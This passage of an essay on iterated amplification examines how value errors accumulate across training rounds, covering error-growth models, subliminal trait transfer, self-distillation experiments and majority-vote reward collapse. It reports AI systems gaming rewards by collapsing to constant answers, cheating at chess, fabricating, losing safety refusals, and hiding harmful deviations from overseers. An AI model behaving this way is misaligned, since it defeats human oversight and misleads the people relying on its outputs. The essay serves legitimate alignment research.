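*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) repeats the comparison with true answers on more realistic material, but without splitting tasks. Llama language models trained on their own labels reached 77.0 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 78.1 per cent when trained on the true labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. These models had already learned much from human writing, whereas the agents of 2018 began by answering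 at random. Self-produced labels can evidently draw out knowledge a model already has, but the result doesn't show that repeated amplification can get a model past an obstruction.

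## How errors in values build up or die out over rounds of training

HCH and the fixed point Ω both assume that each new agent imitates its group perfectly, but a trained network never quite does. Each distillation adds a few mistakes, and the next agent learns from a group of copies that make them. Whether H's values last through many rounds therefore depends on how much each round increases or reduces the errors it starts with.

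### A model with two numbers

Let δₙ be the share of value questions that agent n answers differently from how H would answer them, given enough time and accurate information. A further round keeps some multiple g of the old error and adds at most e of new error:

$$\delta_{n+1} \le g\,\delta_n + e$$

The numbers here are invented for illustration. The variable e measures how inexact distillation is, and g is the factor by which H's group reduces or increases the errors its members bring. A group that questions odd replies may catch half the errors, which makes g 0.5. A group that trusts every reply can increase them. If an answer depends on four sub-answers and any wrong one spoils it, a small error rate grows almost fourfold in one round.

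The table gives the largest possible error when the first agent makes none and e is 0.02.

| Rounds | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.319 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.40 | above 1 |

With g at 0.5, the error settles at 0.04, because half of 0.04 plus 0.02 is 0.04 again. With g at 1, it can grow by 0.02 every round. With g at 1.1, each increase is a tenth larger than the one before, and by round 19 the limit on the error has passed 1, so it no longer excludes an agent that is wrong about everything. Making distillation twice as accurate would delay this by only seven rounds. Lowering g below 1 would prevent it, and Mennen was hoping for this when he wrote that amplification should correct the faults distillation introduces.

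### Christiano's ravine and Armstrong's random walk

Christiano expects g to be below 1 because of corrigibility, the disposition to help the user and accept correction. An agent that pursues its own goals will want its successors to share them. If it has learned a distorted version of H's values, it passes the distortion on, and the error persists or grows. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that a corrigible agent wants its successors to have the *user's* preferences. It can know that its picture of them is approximate and that the user would prefer a better one, so it tries to reduce the error. He compares a series of such agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

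Christiano applies this to amplification. A group's values may drift as it becomes more capable, but he argues that the group will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift becomes large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. In the model, this makes g depend on the size of the error. Suppose g is 0.5 for errors below 0.3 and 1.1 for larger ones. An error of 0.04 then stays the same, but if one bad round raises it to 0.35, it grows to 0.41 and 0.47 over the next two rounds and keeps growing. Designers could therefore tolerate small failures but would have to prevent rare large ones. Christiano grants that some small changes to a mind would still throw it off course, and that designers must therefore choose a kind of agent in which such changes are unlikely. He also calls his argument "not at all formal".

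The argument has a gap, because an agent that wants to correct an error must also notice it. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that H doesn't care about noise from a new bus route, and leaves noise out of its summaries. It would gladly accept correction, but H never learns that there is anything to correct. A g well below 1 seems plausible for mistakes H can recognise, but g is probably close to 1 for mistakes that affect what H sees, however willing the agent is to be corrected.

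Armstrong objects that nobody has specified where repeated amplification and distillation should end up. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he describes the process as a random walk through the space of minds, in which imperfect local criteria determine each step, and he sees no reason to expect it to lead anywhere good. He accepts that distillation might add a little noise but has no real objection to that step.

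A literal random walk would produce less drift than the middle column of the table shows, because steps in unrelated directions partly cancel. With steps of 0.02, the typical distance from the start after n rounds is 0.02√n. That is 0.2 after 100 rounds, whereas 100 steps in the same direction would add up to 2. But most of Armstrong's examples involve steady pushes, which don't cancel, such as H's habit of accepting the first attractive plan.

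He also describes errors that the model can't represent. H's values are incomplete and partly contradictory, and H will settle the open points along the way, more or less by accident. If H endorses friendship without defining it in enough detail, later agents might preserve an empty ritual instead. None of H's earlier answers shows that this is wrong, so δ isn't well defined for such questions.

An overseer's fear that values will drift can itself make them drift. Armstrong imagines being H, the human overseer, in one round and distrusting the people who will hold that role later, when the agents are more powerful. He might have his agents work out which phrases would persuade those people and which tasks to delay. Distillation would then produce a more manipulative agent, even though H acted conscientiously.

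### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky was most interested in Christiano's use of imitation. An exact copy of a decent person has that person's values, unlike a system that learns to maximise the person's approval. But Christiano did not think exact imitation was plausible, so Yudkowsky asked how fast the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact.

He was concerned about what he called the X-and-only-X problem. Developers can often test whether a system's output has some property X, but they want the system to have produced the output for the sake of X and nothing else, which is much harder to test. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it to see whether it works, and a developer can train an AI on that test. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, and the test wouldn't detect this. An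 exact imitation of a person avoids the problem, because its outputs have only the properties that the person's outputs would have.

When imitation is inexact, its safety depends on how the imitation differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought an agent that behaved exactly like Christiano, only five IQ points less clever, would be fairly safe. He expected the safety guarantee to fail quickly against a clever adversary if the imitation's output only had to be numerically close to the original's. The guarantee disappears if people merely have to be unable to tell the imitation from a human, since it may then do anything they can't detect.

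He also calculated how well a harmful difference could hide. Suppose a predictor moves one millionth of its probability away from the messages a person might really send and onto false messages of its own choosing. Every genuine message then counts against it very slightly. After a million of them, the odds that it is honest have fallen only by a factor of

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^{6}} \approx 0.37$$

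Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million samples, and each sample is a day of someone's thinking. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, but he did not describe one. The calculation shows why a tiny e is not very reassuring. An average doesn't show where the errors are, and a few well-placed ones may be enough to do harm. Those errors may also be the most likely to grow, as they would with g at 1.1, because an agent with a secret goal has a reason to give its successors the same goal.

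Christiano's answer relied on oversight instead of exact imitation. First, a smarter system would oversee each agent, with enough insight into its reasoning to tell when the agent had chosen an action for an unwanted side effect. The agent could, for example, share part of its network with a model that explains its decisions. Second, developers would search for situations in which the agent was especially likely to behave badly, or prove that there were none. With both in place, the imitations could make mistakes everywhere without being dangerous, because none would be optimising for anything harmful. He considered both steps hard, and said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

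This is a reasonable answer to the Rubik's Cube case, but it makes safety depend on the overseer. If the copies that assist H have a blind spot, the group that inspects the next agent probably has it too. Oversight should therefore work better on new faults in the next agent than on inherited ones, which g measures. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's 2018 prize expected the error to be larger in rounds that improve the agent's capabilities more.

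### Chains of copies without fresh data

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains in which each learner sees examples from the previous learner, works out a rule, and produces examples for the next. The learners are Bayesian, so they start with a *prior*, a probability for each possible rule, and revise it after seeing the examples. If each learner then picks a rule at random according to the revised probabilities, the chance of picking a given rule moves towards its prior probability as the chain grows, whatever the first teacher believed.

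The proof is short. Write p(h) for the prior probability of rule h, and d for the examples. If one learner's rule follows the prior, the probability that the next learner picks rule h′ is

$$\sum_h p(h)\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h'\mid d) \;=\; \sum_d p(d)\,p(h'\mid d) \;=\; p(h')$$

The prior is therefore a fixed point of the chain, and under mild conditions every chain approaches it.

This can happen quickly. Suppose H gives great weight to costs that fall on future people, while each learner starts out 20 per cent confident that its teacher does. Each learner sees one answer, which fits the teacher's rule 90 per cent of the time. The probability of ending up with H's rule is 63 per cent for the first learner, 43 for the second, 23 for the fifth and 20 for the tenth. Although every learner reasoned correctly from what it saw, the probability has fallen back to their starting confidence, and the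 influence of H's view has all but disappeared.

If each learner saw more of the previous learner's answers, the drift would be slower but would end in the same place, unless learners always choose the most probable rule, in which case the end point also depends on how many examples they see. Neural networks are not strictly Bayesian, but they learn some rules more easily than others, especially rules that are common in their training text. A chain of such networks would probably lose whatever is peculiar to H first. The chain would also stabilize, so it would pass a test that checked only for stability.

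If each learner also sees ten answers directly from H, about nine will fit H's rule. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, these answers make that rule about ten million times more likely than the alternative, no matter what the previous learner thought. In the error model, if a share φ of the training answers comes directly from H and the rest from the previous agent, g becomes 1 − φ and the error settles at e/φ. With e at 0.02, the error settles at 0.2 when a tenth of the answers come from H and at 0.04 when half do.

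Experiments on text models have given similar results. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models trained for several generations on their own output lose the rarer features of the original data and get steadily worse. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the models declined only slightly.

H works in every round of iterated amplification, so the chain is not closed. On hard questions, though, H relies on the copies for the facts. If the copies give H the same misleading summary in every round, H will give the same wrong answer each time, and the answers will be new but not independent. The chain would also close if a model that stands in for H, as in the 2018 experiments, stopped receiving new examples of H's work.

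### A language model as its own teacher

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) tested a chain without H in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request with a short cue attached, while the student sees only the request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The updated student then becomes the teacher. The cue takes the place of H and the helpers, since it is the only difference between the teacher and a single copy of the model.

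The training set was 20 harmful requests, which the models at first refused or answered safely. The cue was the word "Excellent". Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the models on 440 other harmful requests. Qwen3 14B complied with 31 per cent of them before training and 97 per cent afterwards. Phi-4 14B's compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent. The cue "I like Owls" also had a large effect, while "Do not help with my request" had no effect or made the models safer. When the student rather than the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance after training with "Excellent" was lower, at 47 to 57 per cent. Even feedback from simulated users who praised the model's refusals raised Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64 per cent. The models did not get worse at maths or at following instructions.

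These figures show how far the effect can go, not where training usually ends. The researchers reported results from the stage of training when harmfulness scores on a separate set of questions were highest. They left out models that had begun to produce nonsense, which happened when training went on long enough. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect. Training on some harmless requests did, but the researchers had to search for ones that would push the model in that direction.

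Larger models changed more. Among six sizes of Qwen3, the smallest became slightly safer, while compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. A larger model responds more strongly to a cue, so each round trains it on more of the behavior that the cue produces.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that the student learns this change before the cue adds another. Small changes there can turn a refusal into compliance, since safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. If this hypothesis is right, the process resembles the case in which g is 1, because every round adds a push in the same direction and nothing reverses it.

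The argument by induction is that a safe agent and a harmless step produce another safe agent. Here the first model was safe on every training request and the cue was harmless, but the chain did not stay safe. This does not refute Christiano, because nobody had trained these models to be corrigible in his sense, and an H who occasionally read their answers would have noticed the change.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

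An H who read every training answer would still miss some of what one agent passes to the next. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model on the numbers alone, and that copy named the owl as its favourite animal more often. They called this *subliminal learning*, and found that misaligned behaviour could pass through unrelated data in the same way.

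Their explanation is that when a student starts out close to its teacher, training it to match the teacher on any data also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the mathematical argument assumes a single step of training. Iterated amplification would often meet the starting condition, since the natural way to build A[n+1] is to continue training A[n]. A[n] could then pass on good dispositions without anyone teaching them explicitly, but it could also pass on faults that nobody has noticed.

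It is now fairly clear that a student model picks up its teacher's preferences far more strongly when the two share an origin, though the effect doesn't strictly require one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds much weaker transfer between different models.

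The signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in frequency. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In their tests on larger models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers with the original instructions and 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. *Subliminal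 Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds the effect only with LoRA-style training. Tang and colleagues observed it with full training, but only in a model with 160 million parameters. The question is still open, but developers who retrain whole large models may face less risk.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that more complex behaviour can also pass from teacher to student through numbers. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated in every game against a chess program. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the model without this training.

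In all these experiments the student showed less of the behaviour than its teacher. About 53 per cent of the teacher's excess cheating over the untrained model survived one generation. If every generation kept the same share, only 4 per cent would remain after five, so the trait would die out unless something renewed it. This is an extrapolation, since Dubiński and colleagues tested only one generation. A trait can also change as it passes on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes moves more towards a related trait than towards its teacher's. Flattery might then fade while a related fault grew, and a test for flattery alone would show an improvement.

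Checking the training data for suspicious content is not an adequate defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing, and even passed through text that contradicted them, so having H rewrite the copies' answers in H's own words might not help much. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a more promising method. Training on different datasets from one teacher changes students in different ways, but the part of the change that carries the trait is nearly identical each time. Developers can use that shared part to find and block the trait without knowing what it is. For amplification, they would still have to decide which shared traits came from H and should stay.

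### What a drift index measures

If errors can build up unseen, it would help to have a meter for them. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose one for systems that repeatedly improve their own work. Their Goal Drift Index compares a system's current response with its first one in four ways:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}$$

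The semantic part is the distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The distributional part measures how far recent embeddings have moved as a group. The structural part compares features such as length, line count and the presence of lists or code, and the lexical part compares word frequencies. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

This formula has no term for values. Two reports on a bus network might be identical except that one concludes "the city should accept this risk" and the other "the city should not accept this risk". Their word counts and layout would be almost the same, and their embeddings might be close too, so the index would be low. It would be higher for a report that kept the same conclusion but turned its paragraphs into lists. Human judgement has some influence, because Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold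 to fit people's labels of whether sample responses were drifting. But they had only 54 calibration observations, and the weights can only change the balance between four measurements of text.

The results support this doubt. The model Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in programming, 16.8 per cent in maths and 3.8 per cent on questions that test truthfulness. Separate checks found no violations of the rules in programming or maths but 170 on the truthfulness questions, including 91 cases of fabrication. Fabrication is a clear failure of honesty, but the index hardly reflected it, averaging 0.354 for truthfulness and 0.330 for maths.

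Sahoo and colleagues also give a formula for average drift, in which L is a constant and μ is the average gain in quality per cycle:

$$\Delta_{c+1} \approx L\,\Delta_c + L\mu$$

This is the error model again, with g equal to L and e equal to Lμ, so drift settles at Lμ/(1 − L) if L is below 1. But the paper assumes this form and doesn't measure L. It first defines L as the link between changes in quality and changes in drift, then multiplies the old drift by L without explaining why the same value should apply to both. In its plots, the index levels off after three to five cycles, which fits an L below 1 but would also happen if the model stopped changing its answers.

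The experiment also differs from iterated amplification. The model revised its answers in response to prompts, and the paper describes no retraining, so there was no distillation step to introduce errors. Sahoo and colleagues scored quality against reference solutions, which amplification doesn't have. The reporting is unreliable in places. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged, 173 out of 189, as 91.5 per cent in one passage and 27.5 per cent in another. Sahoo and colleagues do acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the index measures distance from the starting point, not whether the starting point was good.

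Researchers could estimate g more directly by planting a known fault. They would train one agent to undervalue, say, harm to future people, run a round with H and copies of that agent, and then put new questions to H and the resulting agent. The fraction of the fault that remained would give g for that kind of error. The subliminal learning experiments already plant a known trait and measure how much of it is passed on, but they leave out H and the group that are supposed to correct it.

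## Agreement as a measure of correctness

A group can correct a fault in one of its members only if somebody notices it. When H can't check an answer directly, the easiest substitute is to put the same question to several copies and see whether they agree. Researchers can most readily study how well agreement indicates correctness by using questions with known answers, such as maths problems and science exams, because they can check afterwards whether the agreed answers were right.

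### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of jurors, n, choose between two verdicts, that each is right with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each juror's probability p of being right is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows. With p at 0.6, a jury of 11 is right 75 per cent of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98 per cent of the time. Larger juries do worse if p is below one half, and with p at 0.4, a jury of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

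The theorem assumes that jurors' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that a quarter of cases contain misleading evidence that fools every juror, and that in all other cases each juror is right 80 per cent of the time. One juror is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A jury of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and all the misleading ones wrong, so it reaches the right verdict in only 75 per cent of cases, and a larger jury would do no better.

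A correlation puts a number on this loss. If the votes of any two jurors have correlation ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

By this measure, n jurors are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. In the example ρ is 0.5, so any number of jurors is worth at most two independent ones.

Repeated samples from one language model on the same question are independent only in the sense that the model makes fresh random choices each time. Whatever makes the model favour a wrong answer affects every sample. Taking more samples only makes it clearer which answer the model gives most often. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of the vote equals the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

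### Agreement on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. The average rose because a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points.

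Some of this harm is less serious than it sounds, because it occurs on questions the model would usually get wrong anyway. If a model gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, a large vote reduces the chance of a right answer from 20 per cent to almost zero.

The weak relationship between agreement and correctness matters more for amplification. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6 per cent, barely better than guessing among four options. This was lower than its accuracy on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna could not explain this and calls it an open problem.

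He also tested a rule that H might use. It takes eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least three quarters agree, and otherwise votes with 64. The rule saved computation but barely changed accuracy compared with voting on every question. Relying on the confident samples doesn't help either, because the Qwen samples that disagreed with the most common answer were as confident as the rest. After writing out its reasoning, a dissenting sample typically gave its own letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option.

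These are small models on a very hard test, and Llama was close to guessing. In maths, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model's answers are more likely to be correct when it agrees with itself. So agreement can be good evidence in one subject and nearly worthless in another. Finding out how reliable it is in a given subject requires some questions with known answers.

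### What happens when the vote becomes the lesson

Voting by itself leaves the model unchanged. Iterated amplification would train the next agent on the group's answer and then let copies of that agent vote again. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a share p of the samples give one of them. That answer wins a vote of three if all three samples give it or exactly two do, which has probability

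$$f(p) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If a new model is trained to give the answer exactly that often, and the process is repeated, a share of 0.6 climbs to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and 0.899, and approaches 1. A share of 0.4 falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and 0.101, and approaches 0. Only shares of 0, ½ and 1 stay the same, and ½ is unstable because a small lead grows by about half in each round. Each round strengthens whichever answer leads, whether or not it is true.

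In the error model with the multiplier g, voting makes a mistake rarer if a minority of copies make it and more common if most of them do. An error rate of 0.1 on a question falls to 0.028 in one round, while an error rate of 0.6 rises to 0.648.

If a model initially gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 60 questions and 0.4 on another 40, its average accuracy starts at 52 per cent. It ends at 60 per cent, by which point the model gives the same answer to each question every time. A single large vote at the start would have achieved the same improvement. Because the model now agrees with itself on every question, its agreement no longer helps identify the 40 wrong answers.

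### Gains from majority-vote reward

Researchers have tried a gradual version of this on real models, without supplying correct answers at any point. The model answers each question many times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Samples that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded samples slightly more likely, and the updated model's answers then determine the rewards for the next batch of questions.

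It works surprisingly well at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that a method of this kind called TTRL raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before. This can't happen in the three-vote example, where accuracy can't exceed that of the first large vote, so what the model learned from some questions must have helped it answer others. TTRL trained on the test questions themselves, though without their answers, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the model would be on new questions.

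Shafayat and colleagues tested the same model on questions it had not trained on. They trained it with majority-vote reward on three sets of maths problems, taking 32 samples per question, and compared this with training on the true answers. Majority-vote reward did about as well as the true answers on two of the sets. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 per cent of the final performance achieved with true answers. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on the test problems, whichever of the three sets was used for training.

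### Collapse to a single answer

On DAPO, the model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training on the true answers continued to improve accuracy. The reward rose suddenly when accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with a few unrelated words followed by the answer 1.

A model that always answers 1 agrees with itself perfectly, so it earns the full reward on every question. This constant policy is one of the fixed points of amplification described earlier, and here training led to it although no one had noticed any starting bias.

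In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on physics, chemistry and biology questions. It improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every question and earning full reward. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. The model could still solve these problems, but training had taught it to stop reporting the solutions.

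In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, only models with extra training in maths benefited from majority-vote reward. A small Llama model gained nothing from it at first, but improved after the researchers trained the model on maths texts and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. They conclude that success depends largely on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. This fits the jury theorem, in which majority voting helps only if the voters are already right often enough.

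Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, for which they used the true answers. The second was to have the original model vote once on all the questions and keep those labels throughout training. Answering 1 to everything then earns little reward, because the labels no longer change with the model. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which researchers can select without true answers by picking those with the largest majorities. The model then did not collapse in three passes through the data.

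Collapse also didn't occur when they trained on a test of only 30 problems. For almost every problem, the model settled on a single answer, after which all samples earned the same reward and there was nothing left to learn. They suspect that a large supply of new questions pushes a model towards one answer that works for all of them.

### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

The early gains are puzzling because the votes used as training labels are mostly wrong at first. In the main experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the most common answer was right on only 34 per cent of the training questions in the first step.

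Their answer is to look at a batch of questions instead of one at a time. In each training step, the program works out a direction for adjusting the model's parameters for every question, then adds these directions together and makes one adjustment. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own direction accounted for less than 1 per cent of the resulting change in the model's answers to that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

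The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions on which some sampled answers were right but the majority answer was wrong. On 82 per cent of them, according to a first-order calculation, the training update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely, because what the model learned from other questions outweighed the false label.

To make this exact, write G_gold for the total adjustment that the true answers would produce and G_mv for the one that majority votes produce. The second splits into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

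$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the right adjustment that is missing from the votes. It acts like a smaller learning rate and does little harm. E⊥ is the *misdirection*, the part that moves the model in a direction the true answers wouldn't. Its relative size, R⊥, is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_gold.

Wilson and colleagues then ask how the misdirection grows with the size of the batch. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority and B the number of questions. Let s_e and s_g be the typical lengths of the misdirected part for one such question and of the true-answer direction for one question. Finally, let ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far each of these points the same way on different questions, with 0 meaning not at all. Then

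$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the correlated jury, with directions in place of votes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 per cent of the majorities are wrong, the two lengths are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors point in unrelated directions, increasing the batch from 256 questions to a hundred times as many removes almost all of the error, and R⊥ falls from 0.22 to 0.02. If the errors have a common direction, with ρ_e at 0.2, the same increase does not remove the error, and R⊥ rises from 0.89 to 0.95.

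In the real model, the errors looked like the first kind. True-answer directions for different questions had an average alignment of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors, the figures were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a reward made of random numbers. So a wrong majority on one problem typically pushed the model in a direction unrelated to the push from a wrong majority on another.

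The comparison between the two total adjustments needs some care, because even two batches with true answers don't produce the same direction. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves. They measured X, the cosine between the majority-vote adjustment from one half and the true-answer adjustment from the other, along with Y and Z, the cosines of each kind with itself across the halves. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The ratio

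$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

estimates how close the two directions would be without sampling noise. It was 1 within the margin of error for all five models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families.

These measurements leave out questions on which every sample was wrong, because the true answers then give no direction to compare with. Majority voting still rewards wrong answers on many of those questions. When the researchers included them, R⊥ rose from 0.43 to 0.75 for Qwen3-4B-Base, but the noise-corrected cosine stayed close to 1. The extra errors apparently made the step noisier without consistently shifting its direction.

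### Random flips and flips by a rule

The clearest test kept the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues took the correct rewards for a set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they followed a single rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

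| How the reward departs from the truth | Responses with the wrong reward | Noise-corrected cosine with the true-answer direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by the length rule | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
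| Matching one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.96 |

Random flips left the direction of training intact even when they corrupted almost a third of the rewards, but flips by the rule ruined it. At the highest level of these flips, training would have moved the model slightly away from right answers. The estimates can exceed 1 because of sampling error, and the estimate for 30 per cent random flips was too noisy for a confidence interval.

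A short calculation explains the result for random flips. If each reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

Training subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes the constant ε and leaves the correct reward times (1 − 2ε). With 30 per cent of the rewards flipped (ε = 0.3), the expected step is 40 per cent of its normal size and points the same way. The direction stays the same for any flip rate below one half.

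The error rate alone is a poor predictor of how much damage a flawed reward will do. A reward that was wrong on one response in ten did more harm than one that was wrong on three in ten, because its mistakes had something in common. Rewards that favour one kind of response everywhere also caused losses. A ready-made reward model scored 0.98, a small but measurable loss, while a reward for length alone scored −0.42.

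Rahman and colleagues' evidence from whole training runs supports the same conclusion. For a share of the questions, they replaced the true answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in maths and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles, got worse once 50 per cent were wrong. Tolerance for errors evidently depends on the model as well as on the pattern of errors. Qwen models are also a slightly suspect test case, because earlier work found that they improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

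### Where true answers still win

Even if the two kinds of training point the same way at every step, they can produce different results. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority accuracy on MATH-500 (the accuracy of the model's most common answer) had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote reward, and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Single-answer accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. Votes therefore produced nearly all of the single-answer gain achieved with true answers, but only about a quarter of the majority gain.

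That is roughly what one would expect if voting mainly makes a model more consistent, but majority-vote training also corrected some wrong majorities. Among the 134 hardest problems in the test, the original model had a wrong majority on 66. After 20 steps of training, 13 of those majorities were right, about three times the rate that a new set of samples would produce by chance, and only three of the 68 right majorities had become wrong. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions. Majority-vote training can therefore raise the ceiling in the three-vote example, though not as far as training on true answers.

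Wilson and colleagues don't fully explain the remaining gap, and doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close it. Part of the reason may be that errors in different steps are slightly correlated. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of any two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the true-answer directions and 0.001 for a random reward. The total error therefore grew a little faster than it would in a random walk. Armstrong pictured repeated amplification as a random walk through the space of minds, and these results are close to that, with a slight drift in a consistent direction.

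Such a push would matter more in a longer run. The experiment lasted 26 steps, and after step 15 the model's answers became sharply more random, a phase the researchers didn't analyse. By step 20 the model had seen about 5,000 questions. In the DAPO experiment, accuracy peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in model, data and batch size, but it suggests that Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before accuracy began to fall.

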